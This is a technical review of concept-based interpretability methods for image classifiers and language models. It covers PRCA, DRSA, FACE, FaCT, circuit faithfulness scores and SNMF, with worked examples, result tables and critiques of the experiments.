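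M₂ is higher when a subspace's relevance is concentrated in a few activations. Relevances of 4 and 0 score 2.83, while 2 and 2 score only 2. M½ is applied across subspaces and is higher when relevance is spread evenly, so 4 and 0 score 1, while 2 and 2 score 2. Each subspace should therefore matter a lot for some inputs, and no subspace should have all the relevance.

This problem has no closed-form solution, so Chormai and colleagues use gradient ascent. They start from a random orthogonal matrix U = (U₁|…|U_K) and take 5,000 steps, restoring orthogonality after each one by replacing U with U(UᵀU)^(−1/2). They do this three times and keep the best result. For the class "basketball" in VGG16, four subspaces corresponded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

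### Patch-flipping results

Chormai and colleagues tested both methods on 50 ImageNet classes with two versions of VGG16 and the newer NFNet-F0, and on seven scene classes with ResNet18. For each class, they fitted the subspaces to 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training pictures. They passed each subspace's relevance down to the pixels, then removed square patches from new pictures, most relevant first, and filled the gaps by inpainting. Each score is the area under the curve of the class score as patches are removed, so lower is better. The next table compares single directions.

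| Heatmap computed through | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 5.97 | 5.30 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 8.82 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant filter | 7.67 | 7.30 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.07 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 5.75 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

PRCA found the best single direction in all six combinations of network and attribution, although its lead on ResNet18 was well within the error bars. On NFNet-F0, PCA's first direction did worse than a random one. It had the most activation, but its total relevance was negative, so it counted as evidence against the class.

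DRSA was tested by ranking the patches separately for each of four subspaces and removing the top patches from all four rankings together. The most informative comparison is with DSA, which has the same objective but uses *a* in place of *c*.

| Division of the layer | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
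| DSA | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

DRSA beat DSA in five of the six combinations and tied on NFNet-F0. It also generally did better at other layers of VGG16 and with 2 to 16 subspaces. This is good evidence that using relevance improves the grouping, but the improvement is modest. Random subspaces achieved between a fifth and almost nine-tenths of DRSA's gain over the undivided layer. Much of that gain therefore comes from having four rankings instead of one.

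Chormai and colleagues also measured how well the four heatmaps separate. If Rₚₖ is the relevance of pixel p through subspace k, then

separability = E[ Σₚ maxₖ Rₚₖ − maxₖ Σₚ Rₚₖ ]

Separability is zero when all the heatmaps are the same. On VGG16 with LRP, it was 7.2 for DRSA, 5.0 for DSA and 2.2 for random subspaces. However, contributions that cancel also increase it. Suppose two pixels each have a total relevance of 1. If each of two subspaces accounts for one pixel, with relevances (1, 0) and (0, 1), separability is 1. If the subspaces instead have relevances (10, −9) and (−9, 10), separability is 19, although the pixels' totals are the same and the explanation is harder to read.

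The patch tests run the network only on altered pictures, so they show whether a subspace highlights the right places but not how much of the output it accounts for. A watermark experiment comes closer to measuring that amount. VGG16 uses watermarks of Chinese characters as evidence for "carton", and one of DRSA's four subspaces responded to them. When Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the pictures from four similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting that subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" logit recovered 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer. The relevance scores must therefore have been roughly the right size as well as in the right order.

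### Evidence that PRCA leaves out

Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, projected ResNet18's activations for pictures of domestic cats onto the subspace spanned by PRCA's leading directions and checked whether the network still recognised the kind of cat. Accuracy rose as they added directions, then levelled off. It returned to its original value only when they included directions with negative eigenvalues. Until then, only the two classes with the largest margins had reasonable accuracy.

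Choosing between similar classes evidently depends on evidence against a class as well as evidence for it. The experiment fitted one subspace to all the cat classes, while the original method fits one to each class. This difference may explain part of the failure.

Their remedy adds two terms to the objective:

E[aᵀUUᵀc] + (1/β)·E[aᵀUUᵀa] + β·E[cᵀUUᵀc]

Here a is the activation minus its average, and β is a positive number. The added terms ensure that no eigenvalue is negative. When β is close to zero, the method reduces to PCA. The network regained its original accuracy with about 100 directions.

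They then used these subspaces to train small networks to imitate large ones on a few classes. Replacing PRCA's subspaces with PCA's lowered the small networks' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points in five of six tasks and raised it by 2 points in the sixth. The advantage over PCA was small, though the small networks also learned from the large networks' outputs, which limits how much a poor subspace can lower their accuracy.

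### Attribution first, then NMF

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, also start with attribution but keep NMF for the grouping. They take up to 60 images that the network assigns to a class and compute an attribution score for each position in a layer's feature map. They multiply the activations at each position by its score, or set them to zero if the score is negative. They then use NMF to factorise the result into six concepts.

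This method uses less of the attribution than PRCA does. It multiplies all activations at a position by the same score, so the activation vector changes in length but not in direction. If a position has the activations (3, 1) and the network uses only the second filter there, a score of 2 turns them into (6, 2), and the first filter's activation is still the larger one. The method can therefore exclude irrelevant positions but not irrelevant filters that are active at relevant positions.

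Herdt and Otero Baguer test each explanation by finding the picture crop that best matches each concept, stacking the six crops into one image, and checking whether the network assigns that image to the class. In a stricter version, the crops come only from pictures that the network assigned to other classes. For "basketball", these included pictures labelled "volleyball", "racket" and "wooden spoon", but the network still labelled the combined image "basketball". The table shows how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes passed.

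| Network and layer | Crops from any picture | Crops from other classes only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, last convolutional layer | 94.1% | 71.0% |
| ResNet50, earlier layer | 56.3% | 30.0% |
| Robust ResNet50, last convolutional layer | 72.8% | 42.9% |
| Robust ResNet50, earlier layer | 22.0% | 14.0% |

The robust network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to mislead a classifier. Herdt and Otero Baguer acknowledge that their stacked images could also count as adversarial examples, and the robust network's lower scores fit that view. The test does show that the crops contain evidence the network responds to. But the researchers didn't repeat it with ordinary NMF, so it doesn't show that attributing first gave better concepts.

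Their method for contrasting two classes replaces the attribution score with the output of a linear classifier that separates the classes' activations. In the robust network, the concepts for "Alaskan malamute" and "Siberian husky" looked almost the same when the classes were explained separately. The stacked image for the malamute got a higher probability for "Eskimo dog" (0.37) than for "malamute" (0.14). Contrasting the two classes raised the probability of "malamute" to 0.50, and the new concepts included grass and the tops of human heads.

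Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the role of human heads by pasting a person into 60 pictures that the network had labelled "husky". The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. A black patch in the same place slightly lowered both probabilities. These results support the explanation, although all the pictures appear to have used the same person, cropped from a picture labelled "malamute".

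### Errors in the attribution

A grouping based on relevance inherits the mistakes of the attribution method. Take the output min(1, x₁ + x₂) again, with both activations equal to 1. Gradient times input gives c = (0, 0), so Σ is zero and PRCA scores every direction equally. Integrated gradients give c = (0.5, 0.5), and PRCA then finds the direction (1, 1), which carries all the relevance. With a grouping such as NMF, one could correct a bad attribution by rescoring the same concepts, but with PRCA the concepts would have to change.

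Chormai and colleagues compared several attribution methods by patch flipping and selected LRP and Shapley values, which did best. But they also used patch flipping to evaluate the subspaces, so any bias in that test would have affected both steps.

Errors in individual pictures may do less harm, because Σ averages over many pictures. An attacker can alter a picture imperceptibly so that its heatmap changes completely while the output stays about the same. Chormai and colleagues did this to 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers, using PRCA directions fitted to ordinary pictures. The heatmaps through the first direction remained closer to the original heatmaps than to the ones the attack was meant to produce. But averaging can't remove an error that most of the pictures share, such as the zero gradient in the example.

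### Does DRSA contradict MCD's result on orthogonality?

DRSA requires orthogonal subspaces, although MCD's orthogonal groupings stalled after one concept in the flipping test. The two results don't conflict, because Chormai and colleagues never tested DRSA without this constraint. DSA and the random subspaces are also orthogonal. The only non-orthogonal concepts came from human labels and scored 2.57 on ResNet18, compared with 2.16 for DRSA, but this difference could have many causes.

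The methods also impose orthogonality differently. Vielhaben and colleagues started with the subspace that covered most of the class weights, then rotated each later one to be orthogonal to those already chosen, so the first concept kept everything it shared with the others. DRSA adjusts all the subspaces together, and its objective penalises concentrating most of the relevance in one subspace.

In the earlier example, the dog's head has activations (4, 3) and the fur has (3, 4). The class weights are (1, 1), so each region has a logit of 7.

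| Directions | Head region: head concept, fur concept | Fur region: head concept, fur concept |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, chosen one after the other | 7 and 0 | 6.72 and 0.28 |
| Orthogonal, chosen by DRSA's objective | 4 and 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Not orthogonal | 7 and 0 | 0 and 7 |

The two filter axes score higher on DRSA's objective (3.5) than the pair chosen one after the other (2.3). With the filter axes, each region gets its largest contribution from its own concept, so orthogonality alone doesn't make the first concept absorb everything. But each concept still accounts for a large share of the other's region.

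The flipping tests also differ. Vielhaben and colleagues removed one concept at a time, which can reveal a stall after the first concept. Chormai and colleagues removed patches for all the concepts together, so their test couldn't reveal such a stall. Comparing DRSA with and without orthogonality on the same layer would settle whether the constraint worsens its results. It would need a different formula for relevance, because the terms aᵀUₖUₖᵀc generally don't add up to a·c when the subspaces aren't orthogonal.

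## Fitting the concepts to the model's predictions

PRCA and DRSA use attribution scores to account for the model's output when searching for concepts. Another approach is to run the network during the search on only the part of a layer's activations that the concepts preserve, measure how much the prediction changes, and adjust the concepts to reduce that change.

### ConceptSHAP: recovering the accuracy

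ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020, takes this approach. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) describes the method as a search for the directions that maximise a completeness score. A small two-layer network rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept scores. The rest of the classifier then runs on the rebuilt activations, and the completeness score depends on how often it gets the class right.

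Each concept's importance is its Shapley value, which is how much adding the concept raises the completeness score, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. Suppose concepts A and B each recover 80% of the accuracy alone, and still only 80% together. Whichever is added first raises the score by 80 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 40. Removing one concept at a time would have given both a score of zero.

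The weakness of this method is that the trained network between the concepts and the activations can perform computations that the original classifier doesn't. For example, pictures of cats might happen to score about 1 along some direction, dogs about 2 and birds about 3. A two-layer network can learn to turn a 1 into typical cat activations, a 2 into typical dog activations and so on. This single concept would then recover nearly all the accuracy, even though the classifier doesn't use this score.

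Kumar and colleagues replaced the trained network with a plain weighted sum of the concepts. Even after they refitted the importances, ConceptSHAP's concepts reproduced the network's top class on only 49.4% of pictures, compared with 85.1% for PCA's. PCA doesn't use accuracy to find concepts, so ConceptSHAP's concepts seem to depend heavily on the network that decodes them.

### FACE: a penalty for changed predictions

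*FACE* needs no extra network. It keeps NMF, with U for the coefficients and V for the concept directions, and adds a term to the quantity that the factorisation minimises:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p‖q), with no negative numbers in U or V

Here p stands for the class probabilities that the classifier computes from the original activations A, and q for those it computes from the reconstruction UVᵀ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence Σ p·log(p/q), summed over the classes, is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets the penalty for changed predictions relative to the penalty for poor reconstruction.

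A layer with two filters shows what λ does. Suppose the filters' activations are 3 and 1, and the classifier chooses between two classes. The first class's logit is twice the second filter's activation, and the second class's logit is always zero. The first class then has a logit of 2 and a probability of 88%. Suppose also that the explanation may keep only one filter.

| Concept kept | Squared error | Probability of the first class | KL divergence |
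|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.33 |
| Filter 2 | 9 | 88% | 0 |

Plain NMF would select filter 1, which is more active but irrelevant to the decision. With the penalty, the totals are 0.5 + 0.33λ for filter 1 and 4.5 for filter 2, so minimizing the total selects filter 2 only when λ exceeds about 12.

The usual algorithm for NMF doesn't work with this objective, because the new term depends on the classifier. The researchers used projected gradient descent instead. Each step moves U and V in the direction that lowers the total and then sets any negative entries to zero. They proved that sufficiently small steps never raise the total. In the experiments they used Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each entry. The proof doesn't cover Adam. They stopped when the total changed by less than 0.001 between steps. The lower part of the network runs only once, so the optimisation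 took about 26 seconds for a class with 1,500 pictures.

### What the bound says

The theoretical guarantee is Pinsker's inequality:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2·KL(p‖q))

If the KL divergence is small, no class's probability can have changed much. A small reconstruction error gives no such assurance on its own.

Pinsker's inequality holds for any two sets of probabilities, so it applies to ICE and CRAFT as much as to FACE. FACE is meant to make the KL divergence smaller, and only experiments can show whether it does. In one test on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302, so the differences in probability could sum to at most 0.777. They actually summed to 0.532, which means that about 27% of the probability (half the sum) would have to move between classes to match the model's predictions.

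*FACE* also argues that the penalty makes the classifier behave almost linearly around the reconstruction, so that changing a concept has a predictable effect. This doesn't follow. A perfect reconstruction makes the divergence zero, but the step that turns logits into probabilities is still as curved as before.

### Results on three datasets

The researchers compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and four from CelebA (celebrity faces). They used only pictures that the network had classified correctly and gave each class 25 concepts. The table shows the results for ResNet-34.

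| Data | Method | KL divergence (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| | FACE | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.874 |
| | FACE | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.947 |
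| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 0.662 |
| | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 | 0.901 |
| | FACE | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 | 0.928 |

FACE came first on all four measures, and did so again on MobileNetV2, where its deletion score on ImageNet was 0.882, compared with 0.646 for CRAFT. The tradeoff was a worse reconstruction than ICE's, with a mean squared error of 0.497 against 0.296 on ImageNet with ResNet-34.

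The deletion score here is the average drop in accuracy, measured from the accuracy on the reconstruction, as concepts are removed from most to least important. On COCO's "train" class, the network recognised only 40% of CRAFT's reconstructions, so CRAFT's deletion score for that class couldn't exceed 0.38, however well it ranked its concepts. FACE's reconstructions kept 100% accuracy on every class, so some of its lead in deletion comes from reconstructions that better preserve the network's predictions.

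The sparsity column gives the Gini index of the importance scores, which is 0 when all concepts matter equally. With 25 concepts, the index reaches its maximum of 0.96 when one concept has all the importance, and two equally important concepts give 0.92. FACE's 0.947 on COCO implies that, on average, the top concept had at least 84% of the total importance. *FACE* treats a high index as desirable because an explanation with few important concepts is simple. But Vielhaben and colleagues had warned that the steepest deletion curve can come from one concept that covers the whole object, and an explanation in which one concept has so much of the importance is close to that.

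The researchers didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts. The examples suggest that they can be less intuitive than the other methods' concepts. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair and ICE's was the forehead, while FACE's was the facial features. The network may really use facial features to recognize gray hair, or FACE's concept may just be very broad.

### Did the penalty cause the improvement?

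An appendix to *FACE* gives reason to doubt it. The researchers repeated the ImageNet experiment with λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10²⁰ and recorded the average KL divergence.

| λ | 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 10⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.466 | 1.744 |

At 10⁻²⁵ the penalty is absent for all practical purposes. Raising it to 10⁻⁵, the value the researchers favoured for ImageNet and COCO, left the divergence the same to three decimal places, and raising it further made the divergence worse. (The main results give 0.220 for what looks like the same set-up. CRAFT's 0.240 would have beaten 0.302.)

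The sizes of the two terms explain the flat part. If both are averages, half the squared error is about 0.25, while a divergence of 0.22 times 10⁻⁵ is about 0.000002. Even removing the divergence would change the total by far less than the 0.001 at which the optimisation stops.

The rise in divergence at larger penalty weights is stranger. If the optimiser found the true minimum each time, a heavier penalty could never produce a larger divergence, because swapping the two solutions would lower the total loss for at least one of the weights. The researchers attribute the rise to the difficulty of matching probabilities over a thousand classes, which would mean that the optimiser did not find the minimum.

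The starting point may account for much of FACE's success. FACE initialises U and V with NNDSVD, a procedure that builds non-negative factors from a singular value decomposition of the activations. On the class "golf", replacing a random start with NNDSVD raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92 and the sparsity from 0.68 to 0.95, and lowered the KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09. By comparison, FACE's lead over CRAFT in deletion on ImageNet as a whole was only 0.14. The first direction of such a decomposition is usually close to the average activation, so NNDSVD may well give FACE an initial concept that represents the class as a whole.

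Some evidence does favour the penalty. When the researchers replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between logits, the deletion score fell from 0.891 to 0.824, which shouldn't happen if the penalty has no effect. On CelebA, which has four classes, they could use a λ of 100,000, and the divergence fell to a fifth of CRAFT's. But the deletion score rose only from 0.604 to 0.635. Running the same optimiser from the same start with λ set to zero would isolate the penalty's effect, which the comparison with ICE and CRAFT doesn't do.

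### Concepts fitted to the surrogate

In the first version of the paper that introduced SURF, Kumar and colleagues dropped reconstruction from the objective. Their concept finder instead searches for the directions and importances that minimise SURF's logit error. They call the result "optimally faithful". The main text of the published version leaves this finder out.

They also let a concept's location matter. Their ResNet50 had no pooling before the classifier, so each class had separate weights for each of the 49 positions in the feature map. The surrogate for a class is

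ŷ = Σⱼ Σₖ αₖ · (aⱼ·vₖ) · sₖⱼ

where aⱼ is the activation vector at position j, αₖ is the importance of concept k and sₖⱼ is the share of the concept's weight that falls on position j. Without information about location, every share is 1/49. The table compares the fitted concepts with those of PCA and NMF after refitting the importances of all three, on test pictures from Caltech-101.

| Concepts | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Logit error, with locations | Probability error, with locations | Same top class, with locations |
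|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 0.813 | 0.303 | 80.5% | 0.535 | 0.097 | 96.7% |
| PCA | 0.719 | 0.216 | 85.1% | 0.460 | 0.055 | 98.9% |
| Fitted to the logits | 0.498 | 0.123 | 94.8% | 0.269 | 0.023 | 99.6% |

Fitting the directions lowered the errors, and adding locations lowered them for every method tested. Kumar and colleagues point out that locations can't help in the many networks that pool before the classifier.

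The algebra shows a problem with the approach, however. Without locations, the surrogate equals the average activation times the single vector Σ αₖvₖ. The 49 concepts affect the error only through this one vector, so the error can't determine what the concepts are. Suppose a class has the weights (1, −2) in a network with pooling. All of the following explanations have an error of zero:

- the direction of (1, −2), with importance 2.24
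- (1, 0) with importance 1, and (0, −1) with importance 2
- (1, 0) with importance 11, (−1, 0) with importance 10, and (0, −1) with importance 2

The last of these explanations contains two large effects that cancel, and the objective does not penalize it. The simplest explanation uses only the class's own weight vector. It explains the "dog" score by the presence of "dog", which is accurate but gives no information about ears or fur. Kumar and colleagues found that their fitted explanations were perfect for networks with pooling, as expected when a single direction per class is enough. They left open whether the gain in faithfulness reduces interpretability.

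The fit carried over to unfamiliar pictures. Kumar and colleagues kept the concepts from Caltech-101 and ran the network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. With locations, the surrogate still matched the network's top class 98.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the best of the other methods. The concepts had evidently captured the classifier's weights and not just regularities of the training pictures. They were still vulnerable to slight changes to the pictures, chosen to do the most damage, which raised the probability error from 0.009 to 0.388. For PCA, the error rose from 0.038 to 0.627.

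### FaCT: changing the network instead

FaCT removes the gap between explanation and network by making a sparse autoencoder's concepts part of the network. The concepts' contributions sum exactly to the logit because Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built the rest of the network from B-cos layers. A B-cos unit with weights w of length 1 outputs

(w·x) · |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

If B = 2, x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the product w·x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. An ordinary linear layer with weights (0.6, 0) would give the same output for this input. Such weights exist for every input, but they change with the input.

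The autoencoders had 8,192 or 16,384 concepts per layer, shared by all classes, and usually allowed at most 32 to be active at any position. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained them to reconstruct activations, not to match predictions, but sampled more of the training activations from the positions that contributed most to the predicted class.

On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with the same B-cos network without autoencoders, across the two convolutional networks and the vision transformer tested. On the bird pictures of CUB, it lost less than one. Accuracy falls because whatever the concepts fail to rebuild changes the network itself. FaCT's explanation is exact for this changed network, whereas in ICE or FACE the reconstruction error is an error in the explanation.

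The exact sum isn't a reason to prefer the autoencoder's concepts over single channels either, because the B-cos layers also make the logit a sum over channels. The argument for the autoencoder has to be that its concepts are easier to understand, and Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this in two ways.

Their C²-score measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different pictures. For each picture, it averages the pixel features from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, using the concept's heatmap as weights. It then takes the cosine similarity of these averages between pairs of pictures, giving more weight to pictures where the concept is strong, and subtracts the similarity that random heatmaps achieve. In the last block of ResNet50, single channels scored 0.09 and FaCT's concepts scored 0.37.

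That comparison is fair because both kinds of concept apply to all classes. The score puts methods such as CRAFT at a disadvantage, because they find concepts for one class at a time. It subtracts the similarity of random heatmaps, which is almost zero across all of ImageNet but about 0.40 within a single class. A class-specific concept can therefore score at most 0.60, while a shared one can score nearly 1.

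In the user study, 38 people rated sets of ten pictures from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent the concept seemed. The sets illustrated 200 of FaCT's concepts and 60 single channels, half from an early layer and half from a late one. People rated FaCT's concepts much higher than channels in both layers. Every participant also tended to give higher ratings to concepts with higher C²-scores, with a correlation above 0.7 for 20 of the 38.

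A rating is weaker evidence than a correct answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the FaCT study, adding heatmaps to the pictures raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point, but the chart of this effect includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps. Concepts chosen for their low ratings would probably score somewhat higher with a new group of people even without heatmaps.

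FaCT also has very broad concepts. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts from an early block, accuracy collapsed after the first few. They traced this to a small set of concepts that were active on every picture and suggested that these store the average activation. When they protected these concepts from deletion, the sudden drop disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still ranked the remaining concepts better than gradients or Sobol indices did. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with so many concepts, the researchers used only 4 rounds of sampling, compared with 32 in CRAFT. Even this took over 32,000 runs of the network per picture.

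### Swapping concepts between pictures

Matching the prediction on an unchanged picture is a weak test. A stronger one is to move concepts from one picture to another and check whether the prediction changes accordingly. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this in *Why Fake?* with a network that detects deepfakes, which are manipulated pictures of faces.

Their method gives each concept two directions. The network writes the concept along one and reads it along the other. The two directions have to differ when concepts overlap. For example, if one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), reading along (1, 0) picks up both, but reading along (1, −1) picks up only the first. A threshold on the reading decides whether the concept is present. Vanian and colleagues found 16 concepts and gave them names such as "fake mouth" and "real eyes".

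They split a picture's activations into a base, in which every concept sits exactly at its threshold, and the amounts u by which the concepts deviate from it. Then they combined the base of a source picture with the amounts from a target picture:

new activation = base(source) + Σ uᵢ(target) · sᵢ

where sᵢ is the direction along which the network writes concept i. The detector's prediction on the new activation agreed with its prediction on the target 87.34% of the time.

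Vanian and colleagues give no chance level for this figure, and the chance level could be high. About 78% of the test pictures appear to be fakes. If both pictures in a pair are drawn at random and the detector is mostly right, about 66% of the pairs have the same prediction before any swap. If all of those pairs kept that prediction, the swap changed the prediction in about 63% of the others. That would still be a substantial effect, but a less striking one. Reporting only the pairs whose predictions differed before the swap would have shown the size of the effect directly.

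The swap also moves all 16 concepts at once. Vanian and colleagues estimate that about 25 directions capture over 90% of the variation in this layer, so 16 well-chosen ones may carry over most of what distinguishes the target. Any other 16 directions that cover the same space would work equally well, so the experiment supports the claim that the detector uses this space, but not the way the method divides it into mouths, eyes and skin.

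In another experiment, adding or removing chosen concepts corrected the detector's mistakes 99.8% of the time. This is weak evidence that the concepts are the right ones, because with only two classes, a large enough change in almost any direction that affects the output will flip the prediction. Some of the concepts' names are also doubtful, since the one called "real skin" was present in every picture, including the fakes.

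### Judging a method by its own objective

A method that minimises the change in predictions will tend to do better on a measure of that change than methods with another aim. This isn't unfair in itself, since we also train classifiers to be accurate and then judge them by their accuracy, but we judge classifiers on new data. Kumar and colleagues likewise scored their fitted concepts on test pictures and on other datasets. The experiments in *FACE*, however, seem to have used the same thousand or so pictures per class to find the concepts and to score them, so the low KL divergence may partly reflect how well the factorisation fitted those pictures.

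A fair comparison also requires refitting the importances of the other methods' concepts. Doing this for PCA removed most of the gap in logit error between PCA and the fitted concepts, so that part of the gap was not due to the directions. The remaining gap is better evidence about the grouping, since both sets of importances then minimised the same error on the same training pictures.

Even on new data and with equal treatment, an output-matching measure still can't detect how a method divides the space its concepts cover. One can test any measure for this limitation by mixing the concept directions with one another, adjusting the coefficients to compensate, and recomputing the score. The KL divergence in FACE wouldn't change, because the product UVᵀ stays the same. The logit error after refitting and the agreement after swapping all the concepts together wouldn't change either. The results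 of concept deletion would change, as would those of a recognition test with people. FACE's deletion scores are therefore more informative about its concepts than its KL divergence is, provided that one also checks how much of the importance is concentrated in a single concept.

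## Neurons, neuron groups and sparse autoencoder features in language models

Experiments on language models usually start from a behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb. Researchers then find and count the components the model needs for that behaviour. If one grouping preserves the behaviour with 100 components and another needs 1,000, they prefer the first.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a logit. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through all the layers. In every layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP adds the result of a calculation on that token alone. The MLP first turns its input h into activations a = σ(W_K h), where σ acts on each neuron separately. Its output is then

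W_V a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where vⱼ is the fixed vector that neuron j adds to the residual stream when its activation is 1.

### Circuits and their faithfulness score

A circuit is a set of components (nodes) and connections between them (edges) that a researcher proposes as the source of a behaviour. To test it, one ablates everything outside the circuit, usually by fixing each component at its average activation over a dataset, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used a score that later studies adopted:

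faithfulness(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

Here m measures the behaviour, for example as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents". M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If m is 4 in the full model, 3 with only the circuit intact and 0 with everything ablated, the faithfulness is 0.75.

A second test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. Researchers call the resulting score completeness, though this differs from the earlier senses of the word, and the best value is 0. In the earlier example with output min(1, x₁ + x₂), a circuit containing only x₁ has a faithfulness of 1 if ablation sets activations to 0. But its completeness is also 1, because the circuit omits x₂, a backup that keeps the output at 1 when x₁ is ablated.

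Faithfulness can also exceed 1. In the two-filter layer with contributions of 3 and −2, keeping only the first filter gives a logit of 3 instead of 1, so its faithfulness is 3. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore use two summaries in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They compute faithfulness for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot it against size. The area under this curve is larger when circuits include components that help performance, so higher is better. The area between the curve and 1 measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the model's, so lower is better. A faithfulness of 3 improves the first summary and worsens the second.

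If we merge the two filters, one component is enough to reach a faithfulness of exactly 1. Counting components therefore favours coarse groupings, as deletion curves did in image classifiers.

### Semi-non-negative factorisation

NMF can't factorise MLP activations directly because many of them are negative. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) addressed the same problem in models that handle both images and text by allowing negative numbers in the concept directions but not in the coefficients. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied this method, called semi-non-negative matrix factorisation (SNMF), to the MLPs of language models.

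They collect activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and minimise

‖A − ZY‖², with no negative numbers in Y

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern of activation across the neurons. Each column of Y lists how strongly the features are present at one token.

Suppose two tokens have the activations (2, −1) and (4, −2). SNMF can describe both with the feature (2, −1) and coefficients of 1 and 2. Keeping Y non-negative means that a feature is either absent or present to some degree. A token with the activations (−2, 1) would therefore need a separate feature, whereas PCA could describe it as −1 times the first feature, giving one direction two meanings. The drawback of relaxing the constraint on Z is that more combinations of Z and Y fit the activations equally well.

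The algorithm alternates between updating Z and updating Y. With Y fixed, it sets Z to the least-squares solution AYᵀ(YYᵀ)⁻¹. With Z fixed, it multiplies every entry of Y by a non-negative factor, so no entry can become negative. To make the features sparse, it keeps only the few per cent of entries in each column of Z that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero.

A feature z therefore names a limited set of neurons. Multiplying it by W_V gives its effect on the residual stream:

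f = W_V z = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

For instance, if z is (2, 0, −1), then f is 2v₁ − v₃. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on MLP outputs finds directions like f but doesn't show which neurons produce them.

Shafran and colleagues first checked whether the features respond to recognisable concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Another language model described each feature from the tokens where it was strongest, then wrote sentences with and without the described concept. More than three-quarters of the features responded more strongly to the sentences containing their concept. SNMF did about as well as publicly released SAEs and better than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of features.

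### Steering with the features

In the main experiment, Shafran and colleagues added a feature to the activations of Llama or Gemma while the model continued the words "I think that". They generated eight continuations at each of seven strengths in both directions, for a total of 112 texts per feature. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the concept, and the researchers kept the best result for each feature. On a sample of 50 texts, these scores agreed well with human scores (a rank correlation of 0.8).

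SNMF features steered better than SAE features in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on sentences without a concept from the average on sentences with it. Difference-in-means is a strong baseline because it uses 72 labeled examples of each kind for every concept, while SNMF uses no labels.

The comparison with the public SAEs is somewhat uneven because it used all 100 SNMF features from a layer but a random 100 from a much larger SAE. A small set of features may well contain broader concepts that are easier to express. The SAEs of equal size avoid this problem, but they were trained only on SNMF's small dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

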